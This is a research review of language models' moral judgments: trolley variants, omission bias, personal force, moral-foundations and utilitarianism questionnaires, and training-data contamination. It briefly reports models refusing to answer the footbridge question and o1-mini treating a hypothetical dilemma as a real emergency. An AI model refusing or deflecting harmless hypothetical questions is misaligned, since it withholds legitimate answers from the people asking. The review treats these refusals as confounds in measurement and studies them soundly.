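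A wider check of the models' reasoning only weakly supports this explanation. Of 517 double "no" answers, step-by-step reasoning made 270 consistent, left 174 unchanged and turned 73 into a double "yes". The models named an ethical theory or principle in 38% of the cases that became consistent and 44% of those that became a double "yes". Naming principles was therefore associated with changing the answers, but not specifically with making them consistent.

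### Omission bias in models from 2026

Recent models are less biased toward answering "no", but they may still prefer inaction. Huang's ratings allow a rough check that yes–no bias cannot affect, because the models used number scales to rate how acceptable, right or advisable each of the two courses in a dilemma was. Subtracting one course's average rating from the other's gives a score from −1 to 1, which is positive when the model favors the course with the better overall consequences. In some dilemmas, that course requires acting in one version and only not acting in another. A model that prefers inaction should have a higher score in the second version.

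Two such dilemmas, one about medicine and one about an endowment, give very different results. The Gemini model used reasoning, and the others had it turned off.

| Model | Medicine, by acting | Medicine, by not acting | Endowment, by acting | Endowment, by not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.03 | −0.16 | −0.25 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.12 | 0.15 | −0.50 | −0.24 |
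| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.50 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.70 | 0.03 |

In the endowment dilemma, all five models favored the better consequences more when they came from inaction than from action, and Opus 5 reversed its answer. In the medicine dilemma, the two Claude models favored the better consequences more when they came from action, and the other models hardly changed. Current models therefore seem to prefer inaction in some dilemmas, but two dilemmas are too few for a general estimate, and the versions of a story may differ in more than whether someone acts. We also can't tell from these data whether models prefer inaction more than people do, because Huang gives the same human rate for both versions of each dilemma.

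## Harm as a means, harm as a side effect and harm by personal force

The best-known contrast in moral psychology is between two trolley cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Either action kills one person and saves five, yet most people accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the man. A preference for inaction cannot explain this difference, because both cases involve acting. Language models often give the same pair of verdicts, but it is harder to say which features of the stories produce them. The cases differ in several ways at once, and models may have learned the verdicts from decades of philosophical writing about them.

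### Means, side effects and the loop

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a 1967 article on the doctrine of double effect, the principle that causing harm as a means is harder to justify than causing it as a foreseen side effect. A rough test is whether the plan would still work if the victim weren't there. Pulling the lever would save the five even if the side track were empty, so the worker's death is a side effect. In the bridge case, the trolley hitting the man is a means, because without him the bystander would have nothing to stop it with.

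The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson complicated this in 1985 with the loop case. The side track curves back to the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one man's body didn't stop it. The man is a means of saving them, as on the footbridge, but the bystander only pulls a lever, as in the switch case. Thomson doubted that an extra stretch of track could make pulling the lever wrong. If she was right, double effect can't be the whole reason for rejecting the push.

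The loop also allows a well-controlled comparison. If a heavy weight stands on the track behind the man, the weight stops the trolley and his death becomes a side effect again, but almost nothing else in the story changes.

### Separating intention, contact and force

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles: that harm is worse when caused by action rather than omission, as a means rather than a side effect, and with physical contact rather than without it. When asked to explain their judgments, people generally mentioned action and contact, but not the difference between means and side effects. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, ran a large web experiment and found that judgments were consistent with double effect and varied little by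 gender, age, education or religion.

People therefore seem to distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect, though they rarely state the distinction. One explanation is that it affects their moral judgments indirectly. Cushman and Young (2011) found that it also changes non-moral judgments, which help to produce the moral ones. For example, if someone uses a man's body to stop a trolley, people may be more likely to say that the harm was intended, and condemn the person who did it for that reason.

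Contact was still a loose description of what makes pushing different. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) proposed personal force instead in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, meaning that the agent's own muscles generate the force that hits the victim. Pushing the man with a pole involves personal force but no contact. Opening a trapdoor under him with a switch involves neither, even if the agent is close by. By comparing cases like these, they showed that personal force matters separately from contact and distance.

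They then crossed personal force with intention. They still needed a case in which personal force causes a death only as a side effect, so they had the agent, Joe, accidentally knock the man off the bridge while trying to reach a switch.

| | Death as a side effect | Death as a means |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | Joe diverts the trolley, and it hits a man on the side track | Joe diverts the trolley so that a man's body stops it |
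| Personal force | Joe knocks a man off the bridge on his way to a switch | Joe pushes a man off the bridge to stop the trolley |

Greene and colleagues report that the effect of personal force depended entirely on intention. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, people judged Joe harshly when he pushed the man in order to use him, and less harshly when he knocked the man off by accident or killed him with a switch. A model that reproduces the human pattern should therefore object more strongly to pushing someone in order to use them than to either pushing or using them alone.

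Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated these experiments in 45 countries. They found an effect of personal force in all three cultural groups they compared (Western, Eastern and Southern). They also found a clear interaction between personal force and intention in the Western group, but the evidence for it was inconclusive in the other two.

### Greene's older dilemmas

Greene had earlier divided dilemmas into "personal" ones, such as the footbridge, and "impersonal" ones, such as the switch. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave 60 scenarios from Greene's collection, some with no moral content, to 30 people and two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. People and both models endorsed the proposed action more often in impersonal dilemmas. The effect had a Cohen's d of 0.69 in people, 2.23 in text-davinci-002 and 12.11 in text-davinci-003.

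The d of 12.11 is better evidence that the newer model's answers barely varied than that it held a strong moral conviction. Endorsement rates run from 0 to 1, so two averages can differ by at most 1, and a d of 12.11 is possible only if the standard deviation is below about 0.083. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to give the socially accepted answer. They also found no sign that the models were more utilitarian than people, meaning more willing to accept harm for a better total outcome. The newer model was less utilitarian than people in personal dilemmas.

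This comparison can't show which feature the models responded to, because its dilemmas differ in plot, victims, stakes and how reasonable the proposed action is. One is about whether to leave an injured man by the roadside to protect a car's leather upholstery, and refusing to abandon him has nothing to do with double effect.

### Coding the features of published stories

*MoCa*, the collection of published vignettes assembled by Nie and colleagues, allows a finer analysis. Two experts coded each of its 62 moral stories for five features:

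- whether the harm is a means or a side effect
- whether the agent acts on the thing that causes the harm (such as the trolley) or on the victim
- whether the agent uses personal force
- whether the harm would have happened anyway
- whether the agent benefits personally or only others do

In one story, for instance, a teenager's death is inevitable, is necessary to save others and requires personal force. To measure how much each feature matters, the team used the average marginal component effect. It is the change in the probability of a "yes" when one feature changes, averaged over the combinations of the others:

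effect of means = average over c of [P(yes | means, c) − P(yes | side effect, c)]

Here c is a combination of the remaining features. Suppose that 85% of people accept a death as a side effect, with or without personal force, while 65% accept it as a means without force and 35% with force. Making the death a means then lowers acceptance by 20 points without force and by 50 with it. The average marginal component effect of making the death a means is −35 points if the cases with and without force count equally.

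Comparing the average for all stories about means with the average for all stories about side effects could give a different answer. If nine in ten stories about means involved force, and only one in ten about side effects did, the averages would be 38% and 85%, and the 47-point difference would include much of the effect of force. The average marginal component effect avoids this problem, but it conceals interactions. In the same example, force has an average effect of −15 points, although it makes no difference in stories about side effects.

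This effect is easy to estimate in an experiment that assigns features at random, but Nie and colleagues used stories that other researchers had already written. Five two-valued features have 32 combinations, which leaves about two stories for each, and the stories also differ in plot. The finding that models weigh the features differently from people and from other models by the same company is therefore more reliable than an exact weight for any one feature would be.

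Overall agreement was also low. GPT-4 put 41.9% of the moral stories in the same category (yes, no or ambiguous) as people did, the highest share of any model. But people's answers put 29 of the 62 stories in the ambiguous category, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 46.8%. GPT-4 did better on the clear cases. Given one story that people found permissible and one that they did not, it favored the permissible one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

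### New dilemmas built from causal graphs

Fränken and colleagues chose causal structures first and then generated stories to fit them. When harm is a means, the action causes the harm, and the harm brings about the good. When harm is a side effect, the action causes the harm and the good separately. They crossed this distinction with two others: whether the harm was evitable (it would not have happened if the agent had behaved differently) and whether the agent acted or failed to act. GPT-4 filled in the details of each story, such as Noor's park renovation. It could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both versions at once, so the researchers had it write them separately.

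People's ratings moved as follows, with 95% credible intervals in brackets:

| Change in the story | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect to means | −0.09 [−0.16, −0.03] | 0.19 [0.11, 0.27] |
| Inevitable to evitable | −0.24 [−0.31, −0.18] | 0.33 [0.25, 0.41] |
| Omission to action | 0.08 [0.02, 0.15] | 0.03 [−0.06, 0.11] |

Making the harm a means lowered permissibility ratings slightly and raised intention ratings by about twice as much, which fits Cushman and Young's explanation. Whether the harm was avoidable had a larger effect on both ratings. Fränken and colleagues report that the difference between action and omission had no credible effect, but the interval for permissibility excludes zero. People rated action as slightly more permissible than omission, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, perhaps because the omission stories add a colleague.

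Like people, GPT-4 and Claude-2 rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means or was avoidable. Their permissibility ratings showed no clear difference between action and omission. The agreement is weaker for intention than for permissibility. When asked what an agent had intended, both models often gave a neutral answer that avoided a judgment, or chose the lowest rating. The correlation between the two models' ratings was 0.63 for permissibility and 0.30 for intention.

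This is better evidence of sensitivity to causal structure than any trolley case, because philosophers haven't written about the story of Noor's park. But the version in which the harm is a means contains the words "as a means to", so a model that lowers its rating could be responding to the phrase. The story also doesn't make the causal structure very clear. In the trolley case, the man's body stops the trolley, whereas the residents' disappointment at losing the park during the renovation doesn't help improve it. Human readers may have noticed this, which could help explain why the effect on them was so small.

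### A lever and a push in eleven prompts

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked whether smarter models become more utilitarian. They reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before answering, said "yes" to pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and to pushing the man 40.1% of the time. GPT-4o, which does not, said "yes" to the lever 41.5% of the time and to the push 0.0% of the time. They assumed that the model knew the case, prompting it with "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", and required it to answer yes or no and give the number of people who would die.

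In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated this in March 2026 with four models, collecting 1,000 answers per model to each dilemma. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he used o3-mini and o3 as the reasoning models. He then collected 100 answers per model to each of seven prompts about the lever and four about the push, including the original prompts. Some prompts described the scene in full, some reversed "yes" and "no", and one asked whether the action was "morally permissible". The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted the sacrifice.

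| | Lever: original | Lever: described | Lever: permissible? | Push: original | Push: described | Push: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 87 | 94 | 97 | 10 | 43 | 9 |

When Himmelreich used the original prompt, the reasoning models again accepted both sacrifices more often than GPT-4o. But the results did not support the idea that reasoning makes models more utilitarian about the lever. Without reasoning, GPT-4o-mini accepts pulling it, and so does GPT-4o once the prompt describes the scene. The results partly supported the idea for the footbridge, where reasoning models usually accepted the push more often, but GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate when asked whether pushing was permissible.

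Refusals distort several of these figures. With the original prompt, o3-mini refused to answer the question about the push 88.5% of the time. Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" cut its refusals from 86% to 52% in the smaller samples, and all the additional answers were "no". In Pfeffer and colleagues' data, o1-mini sometimes mistook the footbridge dilemma for a real emergency and directed the user to mental health services.

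Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low rate of approval for pulling the lever to safety refusals triggered by the advice-seeking question "Should I...?" His data only partly support this. The described version also asks "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o said "yes" every time. Even with the original prompt, it gave 207 clear "no" answers and 303 clear "yes" answers. When asked "Should you pull the lever?", it said "no" 59% of the time and almost never avoided the question. Asking whether an action is permissible also changes the meaning of the question, because someone can think that pulling the lever is allowed but not required.

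The same GPT-4o version also answered "yes" to the original prompt 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% on March 14. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its filtering or other software around the model.

The most stable result is that every model accepted pulling the lever in the switch dilemma more often than pushing in the footbridge dilemma, in all four wordings that the dilemmas share. But the size of the gap ranged from 8 to 100 percentage points. Newer models appear to agree about the lever, since all five models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), including Claude Sonnet 4.6, called pulling it permissible. These results don't show why models reject the push, because the two dilemmas differ in both intention and personal force.

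### The same dilemmas as pictures

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, varied those two features independently, along with whether the agent benefits. They tested six models that accept both images and text. Each model received a dilemma as a short text, as a picture with the dilemma written in it, or as the model's own written description of that picture. The last condition separates the effect of seeing a picture from the effect of having more detail to read.

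In text, models were generally less willing to act when the harm was a means. For Llama 3.2 90B, the effect was −0.42 in log odds, enough to lower the rate of acting from 50% to about 40%. The effect shrank to −0.24 when Llama worked from its own description of the picture and disappeared when it was given the picture (0.06). GPT-4o-mini showed no significant effect in text but a slight preference for harm as a means when given the picture (0.15).

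Yang and colleagues conclude that pictures weaken models' sensitivity to intention, but Llama also stopped responding to the number of lives at stake. With pictures, it chose to act between 30% and 35% of the time, whether acting saved ten people for each one sacrificed or sacrificed ten for each one saved. Pictures therefore changed much more than how Llama treats means and side effects. Misreading is unlikely to be the cause, since the models could copy the text in the pictures almost perfectly.

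### Causal structure or the familiar case

GPT-4o gave clearly different results when the trolley problem was described rather than named, which suggests that it doesn't respond only to causal structure. However, some of its answers to the original prompt asked which version of the problem the user meant, which is a reasonable reply. GPT-4 and Claude-2 showed an effect of means in stories about parks, which suggests that they do more than recognise famous cases.

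*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) hints at how the two influences combine. It tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios that Iranian bilinguals had already answered in earlier studies. When people could push a man, pull a switch or do nothing, 26.9% pushed, 34% pulled the switch and 39.2% did nothing. Both models pulled the switch. When the footbridge scenario was presented alone, both models refused to push, while over a third of the people answering in Persian or English would have pushed.

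Two hospital scenarios are more informative because each compares a direct way of sacrificing one patient with a less direct way. In the first, five COVID-19 patients need a young man's ventilator. In the second, five injured people need either a comatose patient's organs or intensive care that an elderly woman would then lose. The human averages below combine answers in Persian and English on a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), and were calculated from the published distributions.

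| | People | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the young man off the ventilator | 2.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Share his ventilator, which kills him | 4.4 | 4 | 5 |
| Use the comatose patient's organs | 4.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Give the injured the intensive care | 4.1 | 4 | 5 |

ChatGPT's ratings are close to people's in the ventilator scenario. In the other scenario, people on average rated the two options equally, but both models rated using the organs three points lower. Many people may have accepted using the organs because the patient in this story will never wake up. The models' low ratings would better fit the transplant case, in which a surgeon kills a healthy person for his organs. *CORDA* (2026) reports similar resistance to that case. When its prompts told models to sacrifice one person to save five, the models followed this rule more readily in the switch case than in the transplant case.

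Barabadi and colleagues recorded only one answer per question, so these ratings may partly be due to chance. The models may also have applied a general rule against taking organs. Their choices were not very stable across versions. ChatGPT 4 and 5 agreed on 82.4% of the choices, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 agreed on 70.6%.

Most likely, models have learned something general about using people as a means, but a familiar plot or phrase can affect their judgments more than the details of the story. Greene's scenario of the accident on the bridge would test this well. It keeps the bridge, the trolley and the fatal fall, but makes the death a side effect. A model that relies on the familiar case would probably judge Joe almost as harshly as when he pushes the man on purpose, whereas people judge him more mildly.

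## Moral foundations and utilitarianism profiles

The experiments so far vary one feature of a story and measure how much the answers change. Questionnaires instead measure what a person cares about in general, and the averaged answers form a profile. Researchers have given models one questionnaire based on moral foundations theory and another that measures agreement with utilitarianism.

These studies can support three separate claims: that a model's average profile resembles people's, that a model reproduces political differences when told whom to imitate, and that a model's profile predicts how it judges particular cases. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, someone who follows American politics can fill in a questionnaire as a conservative would without being one.

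### The theory and its questionnaire

Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgment rests on a few intuitive concerns. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they concern how individuals are treated, and the other three the binding foundations, because they hold groups together.

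Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the Moral Domain*, developed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to measure these concerns, with six questions for each foundation. Half ask how relevant something is to right and wrong, such as whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority. The rest ask for agreement with statements, such as that chastity is an important virtue. A person's score for a foundation is the average of their six answers, each from 0 to 5. Two extra questions catch people who aren't paying attention, for example by asking whether being good at math is morally relevant.

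*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reports the best-known finding. Across four studies, liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more evenly. Other researchers have usually replicated this, but *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) mentions a replication with smaller effects and another study in which the pattern did not replicate well among Black participants.

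People's scores on the foundations also correlate, more strongly within two groups than between them. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses a Norwegian survey of 1,282 adults as its human benchmark. In that survey, care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and the binding foundations correlated with each other at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two groups were only 0.08 to 0.37. The average respondent also scored care and fairness about a point higher per question than the other foundations, so a model that ranks these two highest has met a fairly low standard.

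A revised version, the MFQ-2, has 36 questions and six foundations. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), which gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, lists the foundations as care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Equality and proportionality replace fairness, so fairness scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Models without a political prompt

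Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the original questionnaire to Google's PaLM and several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, all now long superseded. They asked each question 50 times and kept the most common answer. They then compared each model with political groups in three human samples: 1,613 anonymous online participants, 7,226 American students and 478 Korean students. Their measure was the total difference over the five foundations:

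distance = Σ_f |model's score on f − group's average score on f|

In the online sample, the distance for DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3, was 4.03 from liberals, 1.48 from moderates and 1.23 from conservatives. The distance from conservatives amounts to about a quarter of a point per foundation. Most of the other models were also closest to a conservative group, and Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the training data may have a slight conservative lean.

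A model can look conservative on this measure without having any political lean. Suppose liberals average 4 on care and fairness and 2 on the other three foundations, while conservatives average 3 on all five. A program that answered 3 to every question would be at distance 0 from conservatives and 5 from liberals. DaVinci2's profile was flatter than a liberal's, though it scored highest on fairness and care and lowest on authority. PaLM was slightly closer to moderates than to conservatives in two of the three samples. The distances are stronger evidence that both models were unlike liberals than that either was conservative.

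Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether these profiles were stable by putting random dialogues from books before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores hardly changed, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores were more stable overall. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political opinions, suggests that relevant wording matters more than random text. Replacing one contested term with another reversed which side of an issue a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. A default profile may therefore depend on whose vocabulary the questions use.

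### Two ways of being utilitarian

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Utilitarians hold that we should maximise everyone's well-being impartially, and that no other moral rule limits this aim. The scale measures agreement with these two ideas separately. Five statements concern *impartial beneficence*, the view that we owe strangers as much as those close to us, even if this requires great personal sacrifice. One says that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. The other four concern *instrumental harm*, the willingness to harm some people for a greater good, for example by torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

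*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) adapted the scale for 15 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Because the order of the answer options affected the answers, the researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, half of them with a reversed scale, and averaged the results. Each model reasoned before answering and responded ten times to each version. The researchers discarded 5 of the 30 averages because the answers behind them kept contradicting each other. The table shows some of the remaining averages, with human averages from an earlier study of 282 people.

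| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. The rejection of harm was more consistent across models, with 10 of the 11 usable averages for instrumental harm below people's. High scores for impartial beneficence came mainly from smaller models. GPT-4 matched people almost exactly on impartial beneficence, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below them.

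A single utilitarianism score would have hidden much of this. Gemini 1.0 Pro averages 3.97 across all nine statements and people average 3.50, but the model scores more than two points above people on one subscale and well below them on the other.

The researchers also compared the models with professional philosophers, grouped by the moral theory they hold, and found that the models did not resemble any group. A consistent utilitarian should score high on both subscales, and these models did not. Marraffini and colleagues call the models' combination of views an "artificial moral compass", but the combination is coherent, because a person can think that we owe strangers a great deal and still refuse to harm anyone for their sake.

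The instrumental harm subscale also mixes harm as a means with harm as a side effect. Three of its statements are about harming or oppressing people to achieve something, while the fourth accepts innocent deaths as "collateral damage" if more people are saved. A model that would pull the lever in the switch case but not push the man off the footbridge should rate the fourth statement differently from the other three. GPT-4's answers averaged 2.04, with a standard deviation of 1.75. If it had answered 1 to the three statements about means and 5 to the one about collateral damage, the figures would be 2.00 and 1.73. Other patterns also fit, but the low average doesn't show that GPT-4 rejected all four statements.

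Small differences between models and people deserve little weight, because the significance tests treat 240 or 300 answers to a few statements as if they were independent. To check whether the results depended on the original wording, the researchers had GPT-4 write new statements and kept 90 after three experts reviewed them. Nine models mostly gave similar averages on the new set, so they were probably not just repeating remembered answers to a published scale. Nobody gave the new statements to people, so the comparison with people still relies on the original nine statements.

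*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) uses the same scale but allows models only to agree or disagree. Binary answers can't be compared with human averages on a seven-point scale, and they would hide most of the differences in the table.

### Imitating liberals and conservatives

Abdulhai and colleagues also told DaVinci2 that it was politically liberal, moderate or conservative. These are the distances from the online participants:

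| Prompt | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Liberal | 2.53 | 1.92 | 2.64 |
| Moderate | 3.37 | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| Conservative | 6.03 | 3.48 | 2.44 |

In all three samples, the liberal prompt brought the model closer to liberals, but the conservative prompt moved it further from conservatives. This was partly because the conservative prompt lowered the model's fairness score, although real conservatives still value fairness highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a caricature of conservatism.

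People exaggerate in a similar way. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, had 2,212 Americans fill in the questionnaire either as themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. Their imitations got the direction of the differences between the two groups right but overstated their size. A model trained on what people write about their opponents could easily learn the stereotype instead of the group's actual views. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's imitations of each group with that group's own answers and with people's imitations of it.

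Simmons tested imitation in free text. He took 3,000 short scenarios and prompted four models to explain, as a liberal or as a conservative, why the action was moral or why it was immoral. He then used three published dictionaries to count the words associated with each foundation, and calculated each foundation's share of the total. For example, an explanation with three care words and one loyalty word has a care share of 75%. He measured the effect of political identity as the liberal share minus the conservative share.

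Of the 60 effects (five foundations, four models and three dictionaries), 49 were in the direction found in people, and the other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point. The 49 are weaker evidence than 49 independent results would be, because the dictionaries all scored the same texts and the five shares add up to 100%, so a larger share for care means a smaller one for something else. The prompts also supplied the verdict, so the study shows that models choose politically typical justifications but doesn't show whether they reach politically typical judgments. Effects tended to be larger in bigger models from Meta's OPT family (r = 0.69 across five models), but the relation was weak in GPT-3 (r = 0.23).

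More recent work supports the direction of these shifts better than their accuracy. *Framing the Narrative* found that a user's stated ideology changed models' political positions more than any other biographical detail, including race, gender, age and education, even though the models weren't told to imitate anyone. But *Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) gave the foundations questionnaire repeatedly to open models with liberal, moderate and conservative personas, and found inconsistent results and high variance. Models' answers clearly reflect which concerns go with which political label, but measuring how strongly conservatives value fairness still requires surveying conservatives.

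### Whether the profile predicts judgments

A model that rates loyalty as very important should also condemn disloyal acts. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes et al., 2024) tested this kind of consistency by giving GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short descriptions of people violating one foundation. The study also tried Gemini Pro and Llama 2, but they gave no valid results. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the study as evidence of "moral hypocrisy", a gap between a model's abstract principles and its concrete judgments.

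Such a gap is harder to measure in a model than in people. With human participants, a researcher can calculate R², here the share of the variation in vignette ratings that the questionnaire scores explain. This relies on differences between people, because R² is high only if those who care more about loyalty also condemn disloyalty more. Repeated runs of one model don't differ in this way. Suppose both a respondent's questionnaire score and their vignette rating equal their real concern for loyalty plus separate random noise. If V is the variance of that concern across respondents, and E and U are the variances of the noise in the two measures, then

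R² = V² / ((V + E)(V + U))

If all three variances equal 1, R² is 0.25. If every answer comes from a single model with one fixed level of concern, V and R² are both 0, however well that level matches the model's judgments. A low R² across repeated runs would therefore show only that random variation in one set of answers doesn't predict random variation in the other, not that the model's moral judgments conflict with its ratings of what is important.

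A more direct test is to change a model's profile and then measure its behavior. Abdulhai and colleagues searched for prompts that raised DaVinci2's score on each foundation as far as possible relative to the others. They then used each prompt in a conversation where a charity worker asked the model to donate to Save the Children.

| Prompt | Chosen to raise | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| You would sacrifice yourself for your country. | Loyalty | $144.87 |
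| You believe that some people are more important than others. | Purity | $112.45 |
| You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity. | Fairness | $108.07 |
| You believe in traditional roles. | Authority | $97.71 |
| You do not like to cause harm. | Care | $88.09 |
| You are politically conservative. | – | $23.93 |
| None | – | $92.66 |

Abdulhai and colleagues take this as evidence that questionnaire scores are related to other behavior. But the prompt could have changed the scores and the donation independently. A model told that it would sacrifice itself for its country may give generously because the sentence is about sacrifice, regardless of its loyalty score. The donations also don't follow the pattern that the profile would predict. Conservatives value loyalty and authority more than liberals do, and the prompts that raised these concerns led to larger donations than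 no prompt. Yet the conservative prompt led to by far the smallest donations, mostly because the model refused to give anything.

Neither study shows that a model's profile predicts its judgments, although the idea remains plausible. A fairer test would give both the questionnaire and the vignettes to several dozen models, counting each as one respondent, so that there are real differences in values to compare. If the profile means what it does in people, the models that score highest on loyalty should also condemn disloyalty most, even after researchers correct for some models' tendency to rate everything highly.

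## Whether models have already read the experiments

The trolley cases and the chairman story have been public for decades, so they are almost certainly in the training data of every large language model. This doesn't show that the models are repeating published answers, because a model could have been trained on an experiment and still judge its stories the way it judges any others. Most available tests detect only whether a model was trained on an experiment, not whether that training changed its answers.

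### What a model could have read

A model's training data may contain the text of a vignette, the finding of the experiment that used it, or general discussion of the case. For the footbridge case, the text is the story of the large man and the trolley. The finding is that most people refuse to push him but would pull the lever in the switch case. The discussion includes decades of argument about whether they are right.

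A model would not learn how people answer from a story's text alone, but familiarity with the text could make it overlook a changed detail. Suppose a researcher rewrites the story so that the bystander pushes the man out of the trolley's path instead of into it. People would presumably approve. A model that relies on the familiar version might still rate the push as wrong, which would hide the effect of the change. Familiarity can also create or enlarge an effect when a researcher compares a famous story with a new one, because the two differ in familiarity as well as in the feature under study.

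A model that has read the finding can produce the effect without any sensitivity to means or personal force, and it can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose 85% of people accept pulling the lever and 30% accept pushing the man, a difference of 55 percentage points. A textbook might report only that most people would pull the lever and refuse to push. A model that follows this summary in every answer would always accept pulling the lever and never accept pushing the man, nearly doubling the difference to 100 points. If the model has instead learned that the difference is an inconsistency, it may give both cases the same answer, and the effect disappears.

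General discussion is harder to classify as contamination. Philosophers explain what might be wrong with pushing the man, for example that it uses him as a means, and a model could apply that reason to stories nobody has published. The model would show a larger effect than people do if it applied the principle more strictly, and a smaller one if it had learned the utilitarian reply that one death is better than five in both cases. People also learn morality partly from what others say. But Cushman, Young and Hauser found that people rarely mention the difference between means and side effects when they explain their judgments, so most of them probably didn't learn it from philosophers.

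*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychometric questionnaires and found that the models could recall the questions, apply the scoring and adjust their answers to reach a target score. Such a model could fake a profile, but that doesn't mean it does so when nobody asks for a particular score.

### Asking models to name the study

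The simplest test is to show a model the materials and ask where they come from. *GenPT* (2026) did this with pictures from projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous images. Its questions included whether the model had seen a picture before, which card of the Thematic Apperception Test it was, and how psychologists usually interpret it. The study found strong evidence of contamination at every level.

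Wu and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind on CogGym, their collection of 258 experiments from 100 papers. AI agents converted each experiment into a common format, and researchers checked the result against the original. The team then gave every trial to the 50 models ten times. These are the best R² values for each type of material, all from Gemini 3.1 Pro, next to the agreement between two halves of the human participants:

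| Material | Experiments | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 91 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 82 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 85 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Random answers to the text experiments would score 0.07. Errors in the conversion probably don't explain the gap between the models and people. When 521 new participants took 15 of the converted experiments, their average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. The gap also suggests that the models aren't reliably repeating published results, because they would then match people much more closely. Agreement might still be lower without contamination. Among the open models, agreement rose with size, but larger models can be expected both to remember more and to generalise better, so this doesn't show whether memory is responsible.

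To test for recall, Wu and colleagues took 175 of the text and image experiments, from 59 papers. They removed the titles, authors and human data and asked each model once for the title of the paper, without web access. They then measured how close each answer came to the real title:

similarity = 1 − d / L

Here d is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. If memory helps models match people, similarity should be higher for the experiments on which models match people best.

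| Model | Exact titles | Correlation of similarity with R² | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 of 175 | 0.108 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 of 175 | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 175 | 0.101 | 0.227 |

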